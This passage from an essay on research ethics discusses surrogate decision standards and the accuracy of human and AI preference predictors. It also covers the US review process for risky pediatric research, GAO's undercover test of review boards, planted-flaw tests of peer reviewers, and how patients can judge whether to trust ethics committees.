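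Surrogates generally use one of two other standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate decides as the patient would have if she were able to. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate picks the option that is best for the patient's well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what this patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way.

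Substituted judgment and best interests can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness is unconscious and bleeding, and her husband, who does not share her faith, knows that she would refuse a transfusion. Under substituted judgment he should refuse it, but under best interests he should accept it, at least if he considers only her health. An infant has never held any values about medicine, so a surrogate has little to go on except the infant's best interests. Some systems rank the standards. *Exploring the experiences of substitute decision-makers with an exception to consent* (Parker, de Laat and Schwartz, 2016) reports that in Canadian research, surrogates must follow the patient's expressed wishes and turn to best interests only when they do not know those wishes.

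A surrogate cannot substitute an ethics committee's approval for their own judgment, because the committee may have approved the study largely for the knowledge it would produce. A daughter who enrolls her father because "the ethics committee approved it" still has to decide whether he would have wanted to take part and whether taking part is good for him.

### How well surrogates predict

Substituted judgment depends on surrogates knowing what patients would choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarized their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described a situation to each patient and asked which treatments she would want, then separately asked her surrogate to predict her answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for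 months after a stroke, cannot breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake. Researchers asked both whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

Across 151 scenarios, surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences about 68% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than the relatives the law would have appointed, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

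Later work has not changed these findings much. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* tabulates, the median rate of agreement was 71%, with individual results from 33% to 100%. Some of these studies suggest that conversation can help. In one from 1997, with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, draws on literature suggesting that talking about the end of life mainly leads couples to answer "don't know" less often. A structured conversation may be worth arranging, but a surrogate's confidence after an ordinary family conversation is weak evidence that they can predict the patient's choices.

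Agreement rates can also make surrogates look more accurate than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* presented four hypothetical strokes to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates matched the patients 76.5% of the time. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they matched 96% of the time, but nearly everyone wanted the drug. The study therefore also calculated kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.18 in the best scenario and −0.02 in the worst. In another scenario, the choice was between the drug and a standard randomized trial, and surrogates identified only nine of the 43 patients who would have joined the trial. A hospital planning to enroll stroke patients through their relatives has more reason to worry about that result than about the 68%.

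All these figures come from imagined illnesses, because a patient who has lost capacity can no longer say what she would choose. Healthy people may be wrong about what they would want when ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Real surrogates are also grieving and under stress, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the hypothetical studies overestimate surrogates' accuracy. But a real surrogate knows which illness she is deciding about, so the size of the error in these figures, and perhaps its direction, is uncertain.

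Some surrogates who predict a patient's wishes badly may not be trying to predict them. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Instructions seem to help, since one review found that family members predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. A hospital that wants surrogates to apply that standard should explain it to them, which takes little effort.

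### Predicting without a surrogate

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried predicting patients' choices without any knowledge of the individual. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a small chance of an acceptable life, but not if they will never again be able to reason, remember or communicate. The team therefore predicted that a patient would want the treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of regaining those abilities. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, this rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4%.

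These scenarios were probably easier than average, and many gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat words like "unlikely". Still, a crude rule about Americans in general did as well as the patients' own families.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, a statistical model built from large surveys that link treatment preferences to traits such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction (2025)* describes a working prototype that used data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation. The best of its three models was right up to 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the person's own partner.

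Language models have produced similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions, each a choice between two treatments, and had it predict the answers to 20 more. It was right 70.5% of the time, but only 53% when it was given just five answers. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the survey answers of real people with cancer, and the two-way choices were much simpler than decisions on a ward.

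Sim and colleagues tested a proxy based on GPT-4o, a later model, on living people. Fifteen adults in Singapore told it about their values and then considered five situations in which their heart might stop. For each situation, they recorded a choice about resuscitation before seeing the proxy's recommendation and reasoning. The reported agreement was 86.7%, or 65 of 75 cases. In nine of those 65, however, the person had first chosen the opposite of what the proxy recommended and agreed with it only afterward. The proxy matched the original choice in 56 cases, or 75%. Always giving the most common answer for each situation would have matched 53, based on the choices listed in the paper.

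The nine reversals are hard to interpret. Sim and colleagues suggest that the proxy's detailed reasoning helped people reflect on their own views and reconsider them, but it may equally have persuaded them to drop those views. Either way, asking people whether they agree with a recommendation they have just read is a poor test of whether it predicted their choice.

Critics of population models object that even an accurate prediction fails to respect a patient if it rests on her age and education rather than her own reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond by proposing a language model trained on material by or about the individual patient. They concede that nobody can fully validate such a predictor, because often no record shows what the patient wanted, and a patient who recovers may have changed her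 views. They reply that relatives' predictions are hard to validate for the same reasons, so it makes sense to compare the methods on competent people. Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, doubted that a language model could overcome its inconsistencies but later helped build the Swiss prototype.

The comparison is fair on accuracy, but it does not show that a predictor may decide. A correct prediction that a patient would consent is not her consent, just as knowing that Fred likes fish does not entitle a stranger to order it for him. A surrogate's consent counts because the patient or the law appointed the surrogate. A patient could perhaps give a predictor similar standing, and Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or the prediction. Without such a statement, the predictor is best used to advise the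 surrogate. Surrogates seem to want this too. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should keep control of how the decision is made.

### Research on children that no committee may approve alone

American rules for research on children combine several of these roles. An ethics committee can approve a study on children if the risk is minimal, or if a greater risk comes with the prospect of direct benefit to the child. It can also approve a risk slightly above minimal if the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the child has. Section 46.407 of the federal regulations, usually known as "407", covers studies that fit none of these categories, such as one that exposes healthy children to more than minimal risk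 with no benefit to them. It applies to research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds, and the Food and Drug Administration has a parallel rule. As the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and HHS set out the process, it has these steps:

1. The committee finds that it cannot approve the study, but that the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. It may then refer the study to HHS.
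2. The Secretary of HHS, or an official acting for the Secretary, consults a panel of experts in fields such as science, medicine, education, ethics and law. The public has a chance to comment.
3. The Secretary decides whether the study fits an ordinary category after all or, if not, whether it meets the special conditions, which include sound ethical principles.
4. The parents give permission. Normally both must agree, unless one is dead, unknown or unavailable, or only one has legal responsibility for the child.
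5. A child who is able to do so gives assent, which means active agreement. A child who merely fails to object has not assented.

This route is slow and rarely used. Officials had convened only two such panels before 2000, but in 2001 they received more than 20 studies for review, the first on the precursors of diabetes in young Japanese Americans.

Each participant supplies something the others lack. The committee sees every study at its institution, so it can notice the unusual ones and refuse to send the bad ones further. The panel brings expertise that a single hospital may not have. Public comment lets people outside medicine object, including families like those the researchers hope to recruit. The Secretary can lift a restriction that the committee and the panel cannot, and has to answer for the decision as a public official.

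Unlike any of these people, the parents know the particular child. They may know that she panics at needles, or that the family has had enough of hospitals this year. Only the child can say whether she is willing. All of them have to agree, so a parent's refusal keeps her out of the study even if the Secretary thinks it is excellent.

The parents' permission is an odd kind of surrogate decision. If the study cannot benefit the child, they can hardly say that it is in her best interests, and a young child has no settled values for them to apply. The theologian Paul Ramsey argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that for this reason parents have no right to volunteer a child for research that will not help her. Defenders reply that parents often impose small burdens on children for other people's sake, such as a visit to a lonely relative. This reply is convincing for a blood sample but less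 so as the risk rises, which is a good reason to have other people limit the risk before the parents decide.

### Facts and values

Before choosing a role, it helps to ask what the experts would still disagree about if they had all the data. If they would probably agree, as engineers would about whether a bridge can carry a truck, the problem is mainly factual. A screener suits it well because everyone who might cross wants the same thing. A delegate also works if the principal can write the goal into the mandate, as the collector did with her price limit and list of lots.

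If the experts would go on disagreeing because they care about different things, a screener or delegate will impose its own preferences. An adviser who leaves the final decision to the principal is then the better choice. If she lacks capacity, the decision should go to a surrogate who knows what she cared about and has clear instructions to use substituted judgment. Where a predictor exists, it can serve as a second opinion. Knowing her matters more here than medical training, because a doctor can tell the surrogate the prognosis but may have nobody else to ask about the patient.

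Most decisions mix the two, so the work can be divided. In the stoma trial, the committee could rule out a needlessly dangerous mesh, and a surgeon could explain the remaining risks. If the patient had then said "whatever you think is best", a good surgeon would have asked her which complication she feared most before answering.

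## Testing whether the intermediary judges well

A patient who tells her surgeon "whatever you think is best" is also relying on the committee that approved the trial she is being offered. She cannot tell whether the committee did its work well, because a careless committee issues the same approval letter as a careful one.

We could reasonably presume that intermediaries are competent if bad ones soon discovered their mistakes, as a weather forecaster does when it rains unexpectedly. But an ethics committee gets little such feedback. Many trials that it should have refused will harm nobody, and a trial that it wrongly refused never takes place, so nobody learns what the trial would have found. After twenty years, a member may know how her colleagues vote but have little idea how often they are right. Training and reputation are some evidence of competence, but they are easier to acquire than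 a record of correct judgments.

### The device that did not exist

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested some American ethics committees, called institutional review boards, by trying to fool them in an undercover investigation from January 2008 to March 2009. Kutz (2009) reported the results to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

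The investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery and a company whose address was a mailbox. The device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. Using information from the internet, the investigators wrote a deliberately vague study plan, or protocol, and forged a résumé and a medical license for the researcher. They sent the protocol to three real independent boards, which did not belong to the organizations whose research they reviewed.

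The first board, whose website advertised fast reviews and a "triple check" for quality, never telephoned or met anyone from the company. The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device for sale, which the board could have checked with a quick search of the agency's online database. Instead, it accepted the claim as a reason to skip any risk assessment. The board did not ask to see the animal studies mentioned in the protocol, but it requested a consent form that a reader at fifth-grade level could understand. After the investigators rewrote the form, all seven members voted to approve the protocol, and their minutes describe the device as "probably very safe".

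The second board asked for the results of the animal studies, and the third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. Both raised so many questions that the investigators, who lacked the expertise to answer them, withdrew. In later conversations, an employee of the second board called the protocol "junk", and its manager said she had worried about infection. A member of the third board, who said he had reviewed protocols there for 15 years, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

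The investigators also set up a fake board with a website and a mailbox. It had no medical expertise, and its advertisements promised "Fast Approval!". Five companies inquired. A sixth sent a real protocol and asked the board to approve adding a clinic to ongoing trials that involved invasive surgery. The research was privately funded and used no product that the Food and Drug Administration regulated, so the board could have approved it without registering with any federal agency. The investigators turned the company down and destroyed its documents.

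They had registered the board with HHS anyway. They named it as the reviewer when their device company applied for an assurance, which is a promise to follow the federal rules for research on people. A company must make this promise before it can receive federal money for such research. HHS approved the application, although the law required it to consider whether the board was adequate. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the contents were true. Staff at one of the boards that rejected the protocol said the assurance number on the company's website had made it seem more credible.

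### How much one approval in three can tell

One of the three boards approved the device, and that board could have been a rare exception or typical of nearly all American boards. If only 1% of boards would have approved the device, three picked at random would still produce at least one approval about 3% of the time. If 91% would have approved it, two or more of the three would still refuse about 2% of the time. A 95% confidence interval leaves out only the rates that make the result about this unlikely or worse, so it runs from roughly 1% to 91%.

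Even that interval assumes the boards were chosen at random. The investigators searched online for independent boards and picked three that required less initial paperwork, which may have made them more likely to pick a lax one.

The test is also weak evidence of how boards handle honest mistakes, since the investigators lied to them. Nor does it show much about how boards handle subtle flaws, since two of them found the protocol plainly bad. None of the three questioned the forged license. The investigators also sent no sound protocol for comparison, so the two strict boards might be strict with everybody.

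One case is enough to support the narrower conclusion that registration is not a sign of competence. A real board, which HHS listed as the reviewer on more than 70 assurances, approved a risky device without seeing any evidence that it was safe, and people with no medical knowledge got their own board onto the government's register. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that the approving board then agreed to take no new studies under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, and later closed. HHS added a disclaimer to its web pages saying that registration does not mean it has evaluated a board's competence.

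Kutz notes that the investigators never checked whether the strict boards' medical fears were correct. They did not need to, because there was no device that could turn out safe or dangerous. The first board was wrong because it reached a conclusion without evidence. A good test checks for this kind of error without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

### Planting flaws

Medical journals have run larger tests of this kind on peer reviewers, who assess papers before publication. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn reported inserting eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sending it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded spotted two of the eight on average, and 16% spotted none. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent about 600 of the journal's reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found fewer than three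 of the nine in the first paper, and training helped only slightly. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed it.

These results look slightly worse than they are. A reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for a third, and an intermediary's verdict matters more than how many errors it lists. These reviewers also worked alone, while a committee can pool what its members notice. Still, some of these reviewers, whom a leading journal trusted to judge research, missed serious errors and would have let the paper through.

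Anyone who plants flaws has to decide how many to use. Suppose a committee reviews 30 protocols, each with a serious planted flaw, and catches all 30. If it misses a share p of such flaws in the long run, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. The perfect score therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 10%, but a rate of 8% remains quite possible.

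For larger tests there is a shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the number of flaws.

| Flaws planted, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15%. Whether 10% is good enough depends on what gets through. If a committee sees ten seriously flawed protocols a year and misses one in ten, it approves one of them a year on average.

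The arithmetic is valid only if the planted flaws are independent tests of the committee's judgment. Thirty protocols with the same page missing from the consent form are closer to one test than to thirty. The committee also needs to see sound protocols, mixed in with no sign of which are which, because a committee that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the flawed ones.

The calculation also covers only flaws like the ones in the test. Testers can't plant a flaw that nobody has thought of, and the flaws they do plant may be easier to spot because they can fit awkwardly into a document someone else wrote. One remedy is to use real protocols whose flaws came to light later, with the names and dates removed. Reviewers may also try harder when they know they are being tested. A committee can agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests, which avoids tricking people who never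 agreed to be tested and may keep members alert all year.

### Sending one case to several bodies

When nobody knows the right answer, the tester can only send the same case to several bodies and compare their decisions. Laura Stark, a sociologist who studied three American boards closely, has argued that disagreement often doesn't show that a board erred. In OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), the record of a federal workshop, she explains that boards tend to follow their own past decisions, much as courts follow precedent. Two boards can then differ over one protocol while each treats like cases alike. SACHRP (2023), a committee that advises HHS on research with people, adds that ethical principles can conflict and that boards may reasonably weigh them differently.

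This defense works for disagreements about values, such as how much inconvenience a volunteer may accept for the sake of knowledge. It does not help the board that approved GAO's device, because local precedent cannot replace missing animal studies as evidence of safety. Someone comparing several committees should therefore collect their reasons along with their verdicts, and ask whether a fact could settle each disagreement.

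Agreement between reviewers can mislead too. One research team sent a low-risk survey, which its own board had already approved, to the boards of 89 American medical schools. Of these, 67 deferred to the first board's decision, 17 agreed with it after further procedures, and five never approved the survey because of procedural obstacles. The 67 deferrals provide almost no evidence that the first decision was right, because those boards did not judge the survey themselves. Reviewers in a test should therefore give their verdicts before seeing each other's.

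Boards can also come to agree over time. In *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Sara Huston, a geneticist who joined a board, recalls that in the 2010s some boards were too lenient about genomic data and others too protective. They now handle it fairly consistently, partly because members compare their approaches at conferences. That is probably progress, though boards can also pass on mistakes there.

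### Looking back after approval

The most natural way to test a judgment is to see how things turned out. Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhea, a racing heart and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants heard about them. His death led investigators to a mistake that the board could have avoided when it approved the trial.

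Other cases are harder to judge. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites assigned premature infants to a lower or a higher level of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. Fewer infants in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. The deaths do not show that the boards were wrong to approve the trial, since its purpose was to find out which level was better. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees these boards, criticized the consent forms for leaving out risks it considered reasonably foreseeable. It put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. GAO reported in January 2023, ten years after OHRP's findings, that the guidance was still unfinished.

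At the workshop, Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at a commercial review company, pointed out that some participants will come to harm however good the review was, and that a bad review may harm nobody. Counting harms therefore produces many false alarms and misses many bad reviews. He suggested asking instead whether the board, with the information it had, was justified in finding that the researchers had minimized the risks and that the risks were reasonable given the benefits.

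That is a better question, but an auditor who knows that a patient died will find it hard to answer fairly. It would help to give auditors the original file without the outcome, along with files from trials that went well. If they object to the fatal trial no more often than to the others, the death was probably bad luck, or else the auditors share the board's blind spot.

### What American regulators measure

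GAO's 2023 report counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the Food and Drug Administration inspected an average of 133 a year. OHRP completed about seven inspections a year, less than 1% of the boards it oversees. The agencies use the number of studies a board reviews to help decide which boards to inspect, but some of the reported numbers were wrong. One organization with eight boards reported the combined total for each one.

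The Food and Drug Administration found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections. OHRP found boards had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. The figures are compatible because the first counts only the worst category of problem, while the second counts any violation and comes from a small number of inspections. Neither measures the share of boards that judge badly. The most common complaints in the Food and Drug Administration's letters to boards were about inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. SACHRP says inspectors are unlikely to find fault with how a board weighs risks and benefits, and concentrate on things that are easier to count.

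GAO concluded that neither agency had examined how well boards protect people, although federal bodies had recommended work on this since the 1990s. It listed mock protocols among the possible methods and noted that few researchers had studied them. The method GAO itself used in 2009 had never become routine.

HHS answered with the October 2024 workshop, where a Food and Drug Administration official said that no validated performance measures exist for the protection of research participants. Validating a measure would mean showing that boards with better scores protect people better. The speakers discussed four approaches, and the table lists weaknesses they raised.

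| Approach | What an assessor would examine | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after approval | Whether researchers and boards follow the rules and the approved plan | Takes money and staff to do well |
| Accreditation and peer review | Policies, interviews and, in some programs, board meetings | Peer review is a snapshot, and leaves out participants' experience |
| Participants' experience | What participants report about consent and harm | Participants may not know which failures were the board's, and chance affects harm |
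| Quality of deliberation | How members reason, and whose expertise counts | Live observation needs better methods, and later accounts depend on memory |

Monitoring is also limited because a research team can faithfully follow a bad plan. The evidence for accreditation is thin. In a 2021 survey of 253 administrators at accredited organizations, 73% of the 103 who replied thought accreditation strengthened the protection of participants. But their own organizations had chosen and paid for it, and federal officials told GAO they knew of no evidence that accreditation improves boards. Observing deliberation comes closest to the board's actual judgment, and would probably reveal most if the observer knew of a planted flaw and listened for whether anyone mentioned it.

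By December 2025, GAO had marked its recommendation on measuring effectiveness as carried out because the agencies had consulted the experts, though HHS had not adopted any new measure.

*Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012) describes a study of what boards pay attention to, based on recordings of their meetings. The boards discussed consent in 102 of 104 reviews, but they did not mention a comparison of risks and benefits in 52 of the 91 reviews where the rules required one. Members may have weighed the risks privately while reading, so their silence doesn't prove neglect. But a patient who relies on a committee needs it to judge the risks more than to improve the consent form, which she can at least read herself.

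Most patients also cannot judge the scientific quality of a trial, and a trial that cannot answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) compared the written guidance of 36 boards with 15 aspects of scientific merit. Just over half of the materials covered ways of reducing bias, and 10% covered the control of confounders, meaning other differences between groups that could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Michael Wilkes, one of the researchers, told Kusterbeck that "frequently, no one is examining the science". The study does not show this, because it examined handbooks and not decisions. A good statistician on a board will ask about confounders even if the handbook omits them, and random assignment deals with most of them in a large trial. The gaps matter more on a board without such a member.

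Thomas Harter, who chairs the board at a Wisconsin health system, gave Kusterbeck an example of a board that did examine the science. A surgeon proposed to test whether a drug given during an operation reduces shoulder pain afterwards. The board's scientific reviewers knew of earlier studies that found no significant difference, and asked why patients should take part in another. The surgeon asked for time to explain how his trial differed, and the board postponed its vote. With the names removed, the original protocol would make a good test case for another committee.

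## Giving the principal good grounds for trust

If the Wisconsin board had approved the study of shoulder pain, the patients invited to join would not have known how closely the board had questioned the surgeon. So an intermediary can be excellent while the principal has no good reason to think so. Her trust is warranted when she has evidence that the intermediary is competent, honest and free of conflicting interests.

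That evidence is hard to get, because someone who cannot judge an action usually cannot judge the people who judge it. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Philosophers now call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who has to remain a novice can reasonably choose between two self-described experts who disagree.

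### Evidence that a novice can use

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including the degrees and licences they hold
4. each expert's interests and biases
5. each expert's track record

A novice can rarely follow the arguments, because most of their premises belong to the expert's field and she cannot check them. But she can watch how the dispute goes. If one expert answers every point against her and her rival never answers hers, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether the answers are right. He also warns that a well-coached witness can look better informed than she is. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues,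 2026) describes a similar danger with AI systems, where an explanation may win people's trust even when its content is random. The stoma patients, however, met no rival expert. A committee gives patients one verdict, and its members' objections are recorded only in the minutes.

Counting the experts on each side is easier, but Goldman doubts that the count always means much. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his opinion, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind these examples is not true in general, and he seems to be right about some cases. A follower who chose her teacher carefully from several candidates gives a newcomer some reason to think well of the teacher, even if she has agreed with him about everything since. But when 67 medical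 schools accept another board's approval without reviewing the study, a patient should count all those approvals as roughly one judgment.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a licence records that examiners judged someone to have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A patient can usually find out whether her surgeon is licensed. Credentials are less helpful with committees, as GAO showed when it registered a fake board.

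An intermediary's interests are probably the most useful evidence for a lay person deciding whether to trust him. She needs no medical training to see why a man who is paid for each recruit might recommend a trial. She may not know about the payment, but a rule requiring him to disclose it can solve that.

Track records would be better still, if the principal could interpret them. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, reports that Goldman considers them the most promising kind of evidence, and explains how a novice might use them. A car owner may not understand a mechanic's diagnosis, but she can tell whether the car starts afterwards. An ethics committee seldom faces such a test, and regulators have no accepted way to rate its performance for patients.

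### Where only experts recognize experts

Nguyen calls a field obvious if it produces results an ordinary adult can assess. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely fall down. Someone who cannot follow the equations can therefore trust the discipline as a whole, and then the licences it gives its members. Particle physics is not obvious, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work.

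A cognitive island is a field whose experts outsiders cannot test, either directly or through a testable neighbouring field that depends on it. Nguyen thinks morality is a likely example. A person who lacks moral sensitivity may not recognize the good advice of someone who has it. If she picks her own adviser, she will tend to pick one who shares her errors and will confirm them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious.

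He rejects the more extreme view that moral advice is useless to anyone who needs it. A person with fairly reliable judgment can often find an adviser who is better than she is. But advisers cannot protect people from their own bad judgment, since those with the worst judgment will choose the worst advisers.

Patients can see the results of medicine, but they have no obvious way to tell which ethics committees are good at judging whether it is fair to ask healthy people to undergo a biopsy for the sake of knowledge.

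Nguyen's trap seems less serious when the principal is choosing someone to decide about her own body. A Jehovah's Witness who picks an adviser with the same beliefs about blood may never find out if those beliefs are mistaken. But she gets an adviser who will refuse what she would refuse, and valid consent doesn't require her values to be correct. The trap is much worse when the person choosing is not the one at risk, as when a researcher picks like-minded people to review his experiments on others.

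Biobanks could make this kind of matching easier by giving donors short accounts of five projects the committee approved and five it refused. A donor cannot judge the committee's knowledge of genetics, but if it once allowed a study of the inheritance of criminal behaviour, she can decide whether she would have allowed it too. The examples would have to be fair, so somebody other than the committee should choose them.

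### Signs that outlast what they stood for

Most principals never look this closely and rely instead on signs of trustworthiness. In *Proxies of Trustworthiness*, Harvey and Laurie (2024) use the title phrase for the things researchers do to show that they deserve trust. A proxy stands in for a quality, as a shop might treat returning customers as a sign of satisfaction. Harvey and Laurie discuss consent, anonymized data, public engagement, openness and accountability, and count rigorous ethics review as another proxy.

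They argue that any of these can exist without the quality it represents. A signed consent form is some evidence that the participant trusted the researchers on the day she signed. Research plans change, and the form cannot show that she would trust them with the new plan. Their example is a French drug trial in healthy volunteers that left one dead and five with brain damage. The consent form included a promise to tell volunteers about any important new information that might affect their willingness to continue. When one volunteer became seriously ill, nobody told the others. Afterwards the company and its collaborators refused to publish the data from before the trial, to protect what they called industrial property.

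Harvey and Laurie want everyone involved in research to keep asking which values each proxy is supposed to express, and whether it still expresses them. This is good advice for conscientious researchers, but it helps participants less, because they cannot do the checking themselves, and it does nothing to stop a dishonest researcher. As Harvey and Laurie note, a skilled con artist knows how to give the signals that attract trust.

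A committee's approval stamp is especially likely to remain in use after the grounds for trusting it are gone. Suppose the good statistician on a hospital's committee retires and the hospital does not replace her. The approval letters look the same as before, so patients who learned to rely on the committee because of her work have no way of noticing that it has stopped. Their doctors may not notice either. An approval can also go out of date for a single study if new evidence of danger appears and nobody sends the protocol back for review.

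One modest remedy is for committees to include more information in their approvals and have them expire sooner. In the approval letter, a committee could list what it examined, which kinds of expert took part and when it will review the study again. American boards already have to review riskier studies at least once a year, but a patient usually cannot tell from her consent form when the last review took place.

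### What people say they want

In a 2006 *British Medical Journal* review of surveys about research on stored samples, the American bioethicist David Wendler concluded that most people would give a single general consent and let an ethics committee choose the studies.

For *Sharing of Clinical Trial Data and Samples*, Broes, Verbaanderd and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 cancer patients in a Belgian hospital and asked whether an independent ethics committee should decide on their behalf how researchers reused their samples and data. All but two liked the idea. The other two wanted researchers to use their samples freely, without a committee. One patient who accepted a committee was content "as long as there is just some form of control".

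Several of these supporters still insisted on being told what the research was. One said that he understood very little of these matters and asked what his opinion could contribute, but he was firm that he should be informed. He could consistently leave the decision to others and want to know what they had decided, just as Fred might let his companion order and still expect to hear what was coming. A biobank that stopped writing to patients because they had approved of a committee would have misunderstood many of them.

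The sample was small and probably skewed towards people who trust research, since every patient had already joined a trial and was interviewed in the hospital treating them. Broes and colleagues mention that in 2016 the British government abandoned a much larger scheme to share anonymized health records with researchers outside the National Health Service, after the scheme failed to win public trust.

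Some people want consent documents without intending to read them. For *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation*, Lind, Mose and Knudsen (2007) interviewed parents in Copenhagen who had donated a placenta to a laboratory. Researchers had asked for the donation the day before a Caesarean section, and many parents signed without reading the information sheet. One said, "you know what it says already". All but one still thought it important to give consent in some form, and the parents wanted the documents there as a sign that the study was being run properly. Lind and colleagues compare the forms to props in a theatre.

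The parents were using the existence of a form as a proxy, in Harvey and Laurie's sense, and perhaps sensibly. A research group that prints a form is a little more likely to follow other rules. The risk to the parents was also small, because the hospital would otherwise have thrown the placenta away. With a riskier request, the existence of a form would be a much weaker reason to agree.

The ten people interviewed for *All you Need is Trust?*, the Sri Lankan genomic study, were more suspicious. Criminals in Colombo had been entering homes by posing as researchers, and several participants wanted to see an identity card or evidence of official approval. Others were willing to trust because doctors were involved, an institute had existed for years, or a relative had taken part. One woman said she did not fully believe the legal documents she had seen but trusted the interviewer because of the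 way he talked.

Most of these checks address the participants' worry that the visitor was a thief. An identity card is good evidence that a researcher comes from the institute on the card, but it is hardly evidence that the institute's research is sound or that it will share the benefits fairly. One participant, Amal, went further and asked a doctor, who confirmed that the programme existed and had government approval but could not say anything about its results. Amal reasoned that if a doctor who knew so little about the study vouched for it, he had no need to doubt it. He had good reason to listen to the doctor, who was independent, but the doctor knew too little about the study for his word to be strong evidence.

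The study concludes that consent based on trust can be as valid as consent based on understanding, so long as the decision to trust is itself informed and the researchers are worthy of it. Surveys and interviews cannot show that either condition holds, because they measure how willing people are to trust. If 90% of donors are happy with a committee, that is a good reason to offer them one, but it does not show that the committee does its job.

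### The nurse and the panel

Close relationships can widen the gap. Sarah Wadmann spent most of a year watching a drug trial at four Danish hospital clinics, where many of the patients had diabetes and heart disease. In Wadmann (2013), *Informeret samtykke i kliniske forsøg*, a quarter of those who answered her survey were in at least their fourth trial. Experienced participants often asked for a new trial when the current one ended. They knew the nurses well, exchanged Christmas cards with them, and got more time and attention than in ordinary clinics, where one man had felt like patient number 97. They regarded a trial's design and funding as technical matters for other people. Wadmann thinks good care and good research both need this kind of trust, but she also thinks it can make patients less critical of the trials they join and less aware of the risks.

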